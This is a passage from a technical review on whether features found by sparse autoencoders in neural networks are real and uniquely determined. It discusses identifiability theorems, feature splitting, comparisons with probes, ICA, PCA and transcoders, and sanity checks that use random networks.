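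His fourth step is to explain the failures, and researchers have made progress on this. They can produce gaps in a latent by widening the dictionary or making it sparser, they can nearly remove the gaps with nested training, and they know why each change has its effect. Biologists reached the same position with the mesosome once they knew how to produce and avoid it. The comparison suggests that the gaps are artifacts of the method, but it is not evidence against a "starts with S" direction, which the probe, many different dictionaries and the experiment on "short" all support.

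### Magnification or slots

Features can split as the dictionary grows and still be real. A low-power microscope shows a single smear where a stronger one shows several kinds of bacteria, and both the smear and the bacteria are real. On this reading, base64 text is a category with subcategories, and a larger dictionary distinguishes more of them. Base64 digits do affect the next token in their own way, and the different latents for "the" make different words more likely.

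The competing interpretation is that an SAE divides whatever it is given into as many pieces as it has latents. The clearest case is a feature that varies continuously. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents learned to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and SAEs with more latents had smaller arcs and a slightly lower loss. The circle has no natural divisions, so the number of arcs just matched the number of latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs also split features that are either present or absent into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

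The usual similarity test does not distinguish the two readings. Suppose two runs each place eight latents evenly around a circle, starting from different points. Every latent in one run will be within 22.5 degrees of a latent in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The runs would pass as consistent, although the boundaries between latents in each run depend on its arbitrary starting point.

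Comparing where the boundaries fall would separate the two readings. If splitting is magnification, dictionaries of different sizes trained from different seeds should divide the same broad latent at the same boundaries, and the splits should be clean. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a clean split as one in which a broad latent covers nearly the same inputs as several narrower latents that hardly overlap. If the units instead depend on the number of slots in the dictionary, the boundaries should move. For example, if a circle is cut into four equal arcs and then into six, two of the six arcs cross a boundary between the four, even if both divisions start at the same point.

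Existing results are mixed on whether a larger dictionary shows the network's real features in finer detail. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split, and Leask and colleagues found latents with several parents in a smaller dictionary. The latents therefore don't form a simple tree, but they could still reflect real categories, which can overlap as colors and shapes do. A decisive test would train dictionaries from several random seeds at each of several sizes and measure how often the same splits recur. It would need an untrained network as a control, because some distinctions are already in the text. For example, the split between digits and letters in base64 could recur in every dictionary even if the trained network made no use of it.

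## Is there a single correct decomposition to find?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may disagree because at least one of them fell short of the best solution, or because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well. In the second case, better training will not remove the disagreement. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the data determine a single solution, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the numbers are not identifiable, however precisely we measure their sum.

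For SAEs, we have to ask whether an activation has only one sparse code for a given dictionary, and whether the activations determine only one dictionary. Codes can be ambiguous even when we know the dictionary, as in the earlier example where (3, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) rebuilt the same point of the plane.

### When an activation has only one code

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives the classical guarantee that a code is unique. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation has a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, no other code with fewer than that many active entries reconstructs it exactly, even if entries can be negative.

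To prove this, suppose two different codes rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of directions that adds up to zero. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient in that combination. The other directions must cancel the direction with that coefficient, but each contributes at most μc along it, so there must be at least 1/μ of them. The combination therefore involves at least 1 + 1/μ directions, so at least one of the codes must have at least half that many active entries.

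Applying this to a real SAE requires knowing how small μ can be. Nguyen and Shin (2013), in *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, give the Welch bound, which limits how close to right angles N directions in d dimensions can be. It shows that μ is at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). The GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so μ is at least 0.035 and the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents. Those SAEs used 64. Covering 64 would require μ below 1/127, which is possible for 16,384 directions only in more than 8,128 dimensions.

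The Welch bound assumes the best possible arrangement of latents, and real dictionaries do worse. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5, so the guarantee covers only inputs with one active latent.

SAE codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three colors in the plane have a μ of 0.5, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active color, but codes with two active colors are also unique as long as no entry is negative. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the directions cancel one another as much as possible. If 16,384 directions have no special arrangement, any 768 of them are linearly independent. Two different codes with at most 384 active entries each use at most 768 directions between them, so they cannot produce the same activation.

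In practice, an SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, so we need to know whether very different codes can give almost the same reconstruction. They cannot if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, meaning that every code with few enough active entries has about the same Euclidean length as its reconstruction. Nguyen and Shin report that a dictionary of random directions very probably has this property at useful levels of sparsity, but that no efficient algorithm can check whether a particular dictionary has it.

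In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) construct a dictionary in which one activation can have two equally sparse codes. It contains two directions at right angles, and two more in the same plane that lean slightly toward each other. For example, the first pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second could be (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) scaled to length one. The point (1, 1) then has the code (1, 1) in the first pair and about (0.85, 0.85) in the second. Two SAEs could learn this dictionary perfectly and still use different latents for the same activation.

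This proves that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that SAEs learn them. Nelson and colleagues also measured how far codes agree in practice, using TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents of which 40 could be active. The matched directions had a mean similarity of 0.81, but the two SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. This corresponds to a ratio of 0.40 between the number of latents active in both SAEs and the number active in at least one. Some of the mismatch comes from latents without a real partner rather than from ambiguity in the codes.

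### When the activations have only one dictionary

Suppose a network has three features, each with its own direction in space, and each activation is a weighted sum of two of those directions. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. The planes meet in a line along direction 1, and the other two directions can be found the same way. But if features 1 and 2 always occur together, the data determine only the plane they share, and many pairs of directions in that plane would fit.

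Several theorems show that if the inputs cover enough combinations of features, only one dictionary of the right size and sparsity reproduces the data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that researchers can recover some or all of the original directions even when the data are noisy or they have overestimated the size of the dictionary.

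In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a single correct decomposition. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M directions, that no two sparse codes give nearly the same activation, and that the inputs explore every combination of K features. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer active entries. Any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need another word that means "no sidewalk".

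Peng and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that such features exist. Its conditions are also hard to meet, because there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 features out of 16,384, and some of these combinations are impossible, since no word starts with both L and S. The theorem also does not rule out other dictionaries with more than M directions. This matters because nobody knows M, and Song and colleagues found that runs disagreed on artificial data when the SAE had twice as many latents as true directions.

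Another theorem in the same paper makes weaker assumptions. It applies when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature and no feature in the data occurs only together with another. If the SAE has the right sparsity, it recovers every feature that is sufficiently common compared with all the features it has no room for.

Many features occur only when a more general one does, as "lion" occurs only with "starts with L". Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can still recover when each feature is active, but the directions are no longer unique. Suppose the general feature has direction a and strength 3, and the specific one has direction b and strength 2. Since 3a + 2b = 4a + 2(b − ½a), a dictionary with the directions a and b − ½a rebuilds the same activation with the same latents active. Subtracting other multiples of a works just as well. If a and b are at right angles,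 subtracting slightly more than one a gives a direction whose cosine with b is below 0.7. A comparison of decoder directions would count the two latents as different features, even though they are active on exactly the same inputs.

### A concept that fills a space

The uniqueness theorems require features that vary separately. At the opposite extreme, a concept fills a subspace evenly, so activations are equally common in every direction within it.

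Take a concept of this kind in three dimensions. Since codes have no negative entries, an SAE can cover it with six latents, the three axes and their negatives, and at most three are active at once. Now replace the axes with these directions and their negatives:

r₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, r₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3, r₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3

The rotated directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, so they also rebuild every activation exactly with at most three active latents. When the activations point evenly in all directions, the sparsity penalty does not favor either set on average, although it can differ for individual activations. The code entries for the activation (3, 0, 0) sum to 3 with the axes and 5 with the rotated set, while those for (2, 2, −1) sum to 5 and 3.

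The two SAEs have the same loss and span the same subspace, but the largest cosine similarity between an old direction and a new one is 2/3. A researcher who counts two latents as the same only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7 would find no match for any of the six old latents.

In a plane, even the worst rotation leaves each direction with a cosine of 0.707 to one of the original axes. That still counts as a match, so the seed test does not reveal that the choice of directions is just as arbitrary as in three dimensions. In four dimensions, a rotated set whose entries are all ½ or −½ has no cosine above 0.5 with the axes, so the test would still find no matches if the threshold were slightly higher or lower.

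The example also shows that the data normally determine the directions, but only to the extent that the activations are spread unevenly. If the activations always lay along the axes, like (3, 0, 0), the rotated set would have a higher penalty on every one of them, so minimizing the penalty would give the axes.

With a TopK SAE, even a feature with a single direction may not be recoverable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie on one line. Suppose the line has direction v, and an SAE has two latents whose directions are each 60 degrees from v, on opposite sides. The two directions add up to v, so the SAE can rebuild any positive multiple of v with two active latents. Two more latents, pointing in the opposite directions, rebuild the negative multiples. A second SAE can do the same with latents tilted away from v along a dimension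 perpendicular to the first tilt. Both SAEs rebuild the data perfectly, but no latent direction in one has a cosine above 0.25 with any in the other.

The older sparsity penalty would prevent this, because the two entries sum to twice what the single direction needs. TopK allows it whenever k is at least 2. On real activations, other features compete for the k places, so wasting one usually makes the reconstruction worse. The risk is greatest when k is larger than the activation requires, which is another reason the choice of L0 matters.

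### Evidence for concepts with several dimensions

Josh Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a cycle, which takes at least two dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues found the same cycle in Llama 3.1 8B, along with curved shapes for ages, temperatures and colors. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one concept, recorded the activations at layer 19 and plotted the directions in which the activations varied most. The colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around it.

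Bhalla and colleagues also moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the next tokens changed smoothly. The points in between therefore affect the model's output. It is less certain that the shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense, and the researchers describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

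An SAE could represent such a shape compactly, with a few latents that span its subspace and are active together on every input. The Llama SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained instead used many more latents to reconstruct a shape than it has dimensions, and each latent covered only a region of it. For example, some latents for calendar years were active on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade.

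Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why dictionaries change from run to run. Many sets of axes, and many divisions into regions, describe the same shape equally well, so runs with different seeds can produce different ones. They infer this from the geometry, and it fits concepts that vary continuously, like color, better than it fits the days of the week. The days are only seven points on the circle, so every run may produce a dictionary with one latent for each day.

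Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with one-dimensional features. If the strengths of several features rise and fall together, their sum traces a curve, even though each feature has a fixed direction. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced such shapes for dates and colors. We therefore can't use a plot of a curve to choose between the two accounts, which differ over whether every good dictionary would contain the same individual directions that make up the curve.

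### Testing the case for one decomposition

Peng and colleagues derive testable predictions from their theorems. If each larger dictionary recovers more of the same fixed features, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, which turn a text into a single vector. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the latents for the Google model and 69 percent for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents.

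Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also overlap, because both collections contain the same common features. Between 26 and 59 percent of the dictionary directions matched. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. At most 15 percent of its directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts does not explain the overlap by itself.

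They also predicted that general features lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. For words that start with "a", a latent that covered the whole group existed in small dictionaries, disappeared in medium ones and came back in the largest. It no longer disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that gaps like those Chanin and colleagues found come largely from overly strict sparsity settings, not from dictionary size alone.

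These results count against the idea that an SAE cuts activations into arbitrary pieces just to use all its latents. They support the uniqueness theorem less directly. If a concept has natural clusters, like the seven days of the week, latents for those clusters would also persist across dictionary sizes, even if the network stored the concept as a plane. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the final features, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger dictionary would split them again. Embeddings may also differ from the internal layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test.

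### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a learned dictionary against the true one on artificial data (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026). Nelson and colleagues built noise-free data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They compared ordinary TopK SAEs, SAEs that allow negative entries, and a third version that adds a penalty for overlap between directions that are active together and an encoder that refines the code in five steps. The table shows how closely runs with different seeds agreed. The overlap of active latents is measured as before.

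| SAE | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: overlap of active latents | Pythia 160M: similarity of directions | Pythia 160M: overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The poor result for TopK on artificial data is weak evidence about real features. Nelson and colleagues gave each true feature both positive and negative strengths, so an SAE whose latents can't be negative would need 8,192 of them to represent the features, but theirs had 4,096.

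In the middle row, the dictionaries were nearly the same from run to run, but the active latents overlapped by only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues applied a slower algorithm for finding sparse codes to the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. The codes were therefore almost unique, but the SAE's one-layer encoder did not find them.

With the better encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as this agreement between runs, because nobody can compare a dictionary learned from a real network with the true one. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct almost every activation well, the directions that occur together are close enough to perpendicular, and the data are varied enough. They replaced their original assumption about variety after a computer check of the proof showed that it was too weak. On the artificial data,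 the true dictionary is a perfect solution, so under these conditions, runs that fit almost perfectly must also be close to it.

On Pythia, the same SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs get stuck at different solutions. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations do not meet the conditions, because they are not sums of a few thousand separate directions or because some concepts fill whole subspaces. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. But the method recovers a unique dictionary when there is one, so its low agreement on Pythia is some reason to doubt that Pythia's activations have a unique dictionary of that size and sparsity.

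### When the subspace is fixed and the directions are not

If the activations determine a subspace but not the directions within it, a latent in that subspace is a poor candidate for a real part, because a rotated latent would be equally well supported. The subspace stays the same under every rotation, so it is the better candidate by the second step of Wimsatt's procedure. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different seeds occupy similar regions also suggests this. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in factor analysis, where the factors can be rotated.

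If the subspace is the real part, researchers should look for the group of latents that spans it. These latents can be at right angles to each other, so researchers can't rely on similar directions to find them. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of grouping latents for colors, days and temperatures. Two measures based on which latents are active together recovered the groups, but decoder similarity did not. Experiments also need to act on the whole group, because removing only one of several latents that share a concept can make the concept look less important than it is.

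Some directions inside a subspace may still be real. An SAE is trained only on activations, without using the weights of the layers that read them. Suppose the next layer has a neuron that responds only to the first coordinate of the three-dimensional concept above, and only when that coordinate is positive. The rotated set would still fit the activations as well as the axes do, but the network would use the first axis in a way that it does not use r₁. Interventions on the network could then distinguish the two sets, which the activations alone cannot do.

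Interventions do not always leave a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search completely. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Many different subsets of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also wrote down two different algorithms for XOR and swapped in values from other inputs to find places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in more than one place.

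Méloux and colleagues discuss whether to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behavior, or only explanations that meet several complementary criteria. The second option is close to Wimsatt's test, and it requires methods that do not share the SAE's assumptions.

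## Do independent methods find the same features?

Wimsatt's test requires methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two SAEs trained with different seeds do not meet that standard, because they make the same assumptions. Researchers can also look for a feature with labeled examples, with other decompositions, in a separately trained network, or by changing the network's activations. Each of these methods drops some of the SAE's assumptions and keeps others. Two methods that share a false assumption can agree on a false result, as the methods that used chemical fixatives did on the mesosome.

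| Way of reaching a feature | What changes | What it still shares with the first SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | The starting weights | Network, text, loss, dictionary size and sparsity |
| Another type of SAE | The rule that enforces sparsity | Activations; the assumption that they are sparse sums of directions |
| Other training text | The activations | Network and loss; whatever the two collections of text have in common |
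| Supervised probe | Labeled examples replace the sparsity requirement | Activations; the assumption that a concept has one direction |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Looks for directions with unusual distributions | Activations; linearity; a preference for rarely active directions |
| Matrix factorization, such as principal component analysis (PCA) | Fits a small set of directions, often without requiring sparsity | Activations; linearity |
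| Transcoder | Predicts a layer's output from its input | Sparsity; the assumption that the output is a sum of directions |
| Parameter decomposition | Splits the network's weights instead of its activations | The assumption that each input uses only a few components |
| Separately trained network | All the weights of the network | Similar text and architecture; usually the SAE method itself |
| Intervention | Measures effects on the output | Often the direction, if it came from an SAE |

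Most of these methods treat a feature as a direction. If a network represents a concept as a curve or a region of activation space, they could all misdescribe it in the same way. Labels could also introduce shared error, because researchers often compare features from two methods by their verbal descriptions. If the same language model wrote both sets, the descriptions may be similar because of how that model writes.

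### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure traits such as anxiety, because every method has its own bias. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each and putting the correlations between all the measurements in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose researchers measure anxiety and shyness with a questionnaire and also ask observers to rate both. If the two measures of anxiety correlate at 0.6, and the questionnaire's scores for anxiety and shyness correlate at 0.2, the questionnaire probably measures anxiety. If the two numbers are reversed, its scores probably depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on how anxious they are.

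The matrix tests convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that measurements of different traits agree less. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ratings of physical strain at work, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Repeated measurements of one trait by one method should correlate most strongly. Measurements of the same trait by two methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses the same reasoning to check whether 56 AI benchmarks measure the concepts people assign to them.

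When we apply the matrix to SAEs, the traits are features and the methods are the rows of the table above. Checking only for convergence can mislead us. For example, on English and French texts, a latent for French might agree perfectly with a French probe, but it would agree just as well with a probe for "not English". We would need texts in other languages to tell the two apart.

### Latents and supervised probes

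Probes are the most common check on latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B and another on an SAE's codes for those activations. The codes did not improve the predictions, even when there were few examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a second test, of 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. One was a probe, and another asked a language model whether the text contained the concept.

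These results are weak evidence about whether latents match parts of the network. As Peng, Movva and colleagues point out, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation, so the probe on the activation starts with an advantage. Comparing the probe with a single latent is more informative, because people who call a latent a feature mean that one latent picks out one thing.

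*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that predicts protein structure. The study measured how well each method detected helices and strands, two common shapes in a protein chain, using F1, which is 1 if a method finds every case and raises no false alarms. The best single latent scored 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, while an ordinary probe scored 0.85 and 0.82. A probe using all the latents recovered about 97 percent of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the model, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information but spread it over several latents.

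The gap between single latents and probes may exist because the SAE divided something that the network treats as one unit, or because "strand" is a category that biologists use but the network doesn't. The same ambiguity affects *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a network for particle physics. A probe predicted how wrong the network's estimate of a particle's direction would be, with a score of 0.925 where guessing gives 0.5, but no single latent met the study's criteria for this task.

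Artificial data remove the ambiguity because researchers choose the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), probes for the 4,096 most frequent true features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. This gap must come from the SAEs. The result shows that SAEs can miss real features that a linear method can read, but it doesn't prove that SAEs cause the whole gap in real networks.

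Probes can only check concepts that somebody has already thought of and labeled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends supervised methods for concepts defined in advance and SAEs for exploration, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for a similar division. This is a sensible way to choose tools, but it means that probes cannot confirm the latents for which SAEs are most useful until somebody labels examples.

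One test is to train an SAE without category labels and check whether it finds the categories anyway. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with images. SAEs had latents for both "person" and "toilet" that were active on the whole object, while a clustering method missed "person" and PCA missed "toilet". Because the SAE never saw the labels, its agreement with them is more independent than agreement between seeds. However, the researchers used the labels to pick the best latent for each category, and among thousands of latents some will fit a category by luck.

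### Other decompositions

ICA first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions along which their values are least like a bell curve, because a mixture of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve, and a very different distribution may come from a single source.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Earlier researchers had found ICA weak on language models, but part of the problem was numerical. With a million activations from each of GPT-2's 12 layers, the standard procedure settled on a solution in only two layers. When Liu and Han scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a solution once at least 95 percent of its directions had settled, the procedure worked for ten layers.

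Many of the ICA directions were similar to the decoder directions of published SAEs, but others had no single latent that captured them well. ICA directions often responded strongly to sets of related tokens, while SAE latents more often responded to particular tokens. ICA can't find more directions than the space has dimensions, at most 768 for GPT-2, so it could not have matched most of the latents in a large dictionary.

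ICA is less independent of SAEs than it looks. On excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution is from a bell curve, a bell curve scores 0, a feature switched on for half of all tokens scores −2, and one switched on for 1 percent scores 95. Searching for distributions far from a bell curve is therefore largely a search for rarely active features, which is close to what the sparsity requirement asks for. When ICA and an SAE find the same feature, we can rule out the SAE's encoder, loss and dictionary size as its source, but both methods may still prefer rarely active directions to the ones the network uses.

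Unlike SAEs, PCA does not favor sparse features. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compared 128 SAE features of online posts with 128 PCA directions. Of the SAE features, 76 had a one-to-one match, 42 matched only as splits or merges of PCA directions, and 10 had no match. This agreement is encouraging, but the features describe whole posts and include broad topics such as therapy, and any reasonable method may find the main topics in a collection of texts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the narrow latents of a large dictionary are real.

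An SAE uses a sparse code to reconstruct an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder uses one to predict a layer's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a network with known true directions. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity rules, over three seeds each. An SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with directions that fit the geometry of the activations but are unrelated to how the layer works.

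By the usual threshold of 0.7, an SAE direction of average quality in this test would not match the true feature, and a transcoder direction of average quality would only just match it. If real networks resemble this one, a feature that both methods find deserves much more trust than one that only an SAE finds.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) drops the assumption that a single set of directions serves the whole activation space. It groups activations into regions and gives each region its own center and a few local directions. People could interpret most of the features that contributed strongly to its decompositions, with an average score of 0.96 against 0.29 for SAEs. The scores measure interpretability, so they don't show whether the two methods found the same features. If they did not, the regions would be a competing account of the network's parts.

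### Separately trained networks

A feature that appears in several separately trained networks can't be an accident of one network's training. A network may also have real parts that others lack, so a feature found in only one network could still be real.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that training an SAE on each network and then pairing the latents that are active on the same text matches only a minority of latents. They instead trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder directions, but latent 500, for example, is the same latent in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance as separate SAEs did. The activity of its latents was 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as that of separately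 trained latents paired afterwards.

Some of this agreement comes from the training. The loss rewards rebuilding one model's activation from another model's code, and during half of the training steps a single model chooses the active latents for all four. Ognev and colleagues examined how much such constraints matter by comparing their method with an earlier one, SPARC. SPARC had higher correlations when the models chose the active latents together but lower ones when each model chose alone, so part of its apparent agreement had come from the joint choice.

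The small loss of accuracy is better evidence, because the constraints could not guarantee it. If the four models had little in common, forcing them to share a dictionary should have made the reconstructions much worse. So the models hold similar information about the same text, but they may not have the same units. If a concept fills a subspace evenly in every model, as in the three-dimensional example, a rotated set of latents would work as well for all four models as the original set.

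*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of several models into a common space and then trains one SAE there. On the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, and the overlap was just as large for a model left out of the SAE's training. Nelson and colleagues trained two SAEs on one model from different seeds, and these shared about 23 of 40. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests that changing the SAE can affect the result more than changing the network does.

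*Semantic Convergence* (2025) also reports that SAE features remain similar between language models of different sizes. Its measures compare whole sets of features, so they can give high scores even if many individual latents have no exact counterpart.

### Filling in the matrix

The table below fills in part of the matrix for SAE latents, using these studies and some results from earlier sections. Each row is a method that researchers have compared with an SAE. A dash means that these studies do not provide an entry.

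| Compared with an SAE latent | Do the methods agree on the same feature? | Do they keep different features apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Latents from another seed (Pythia 70M) | Typical correlation of activity between matched latents is 0.90 | Yes: at most 0.03 for the second-best match |
| Probes for first letters (Gemma 2) | Partly: latents in very sparse SAEs miss many words that start with their letter | Mostly: the same latents are rarely active on other letters |
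| ICA (three language models) | Partly: many directions match, some have no counterpart | – |
| PCA (online posts) | 76 of 128 features match one to one | Partly: 42 more match only through splits and merges |
| Transcoder (known true directions) | Average similarity to the truth is 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE | – |
| Latents from another network | A minority of separately trained latents match | – |
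| Parameter decomposition | – | – |

The strongest entries are in the first row, where the methods are least independent. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, that row measures reliability, which is how well a method agrees with itself. Only the rows for first letters and PCA have both a truly different method and an entry in each column, and the PCA row is about the broad topics of whole posts. Latents for first letters do fairly well on the discriminant test but less well on the convergent test, because of absorption.

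A fuller test would start with pairs of concepts that are easy to confuse, such as deception and sarcasm. Researchers could train probes for both concepts, then find the closest matches to each probe among SAE latents from several seeds, ICA components and transcoder latents, all from the same layer. They could then check whether the methods' versions of "deception" agree more with each other than with any method's version of "sarcasm".

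### SAEs on untrained networks

Another check is to apply a method to a system in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5 percent, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

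The paper uses "dead salmon" for cases in which a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is the language model BERT with random weights, tested on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple search for correlations and a probe both seemed to find information about whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes results like the correlations, but it does not help when an effect is much larger than chance and no larger than in a random network. In those cases, researchers need to compare against the random network.

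Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent had been active on those tokens.

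The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not pass every latent.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so an SAE can recover features of the text from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

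The control shows that a clear label is almost no evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned, because latents that only reflect the text pass this test nearly as often. The label itself can still be correct. For example, a latent in a random network can respond to the word "Paris" and be labeled accurately.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones: how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not imply that SAEs fail on trained models. The control also doesn't undermine agreement between seeds as a test, since Gerasimov and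 colleagues found many stable latents in the trained GPT-2 and few in the random one.

The result also depends on the model and the data. Random weights lowered the label scores considerably in small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs also extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, unlike in language, need not be rare in the input, so a random network would not preserve them in a sparse form.

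### SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE. They first tested four types of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, but the other three SAEs learned a different solution that reconstructed the data tolerably well.

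With more realistic data, in which some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the other three SAEs found between 7 and 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four, so it gave no reason to prefer one SAE to another. Similar reconstruction quality is therefore not evidence that different types of SAE have found the same features.

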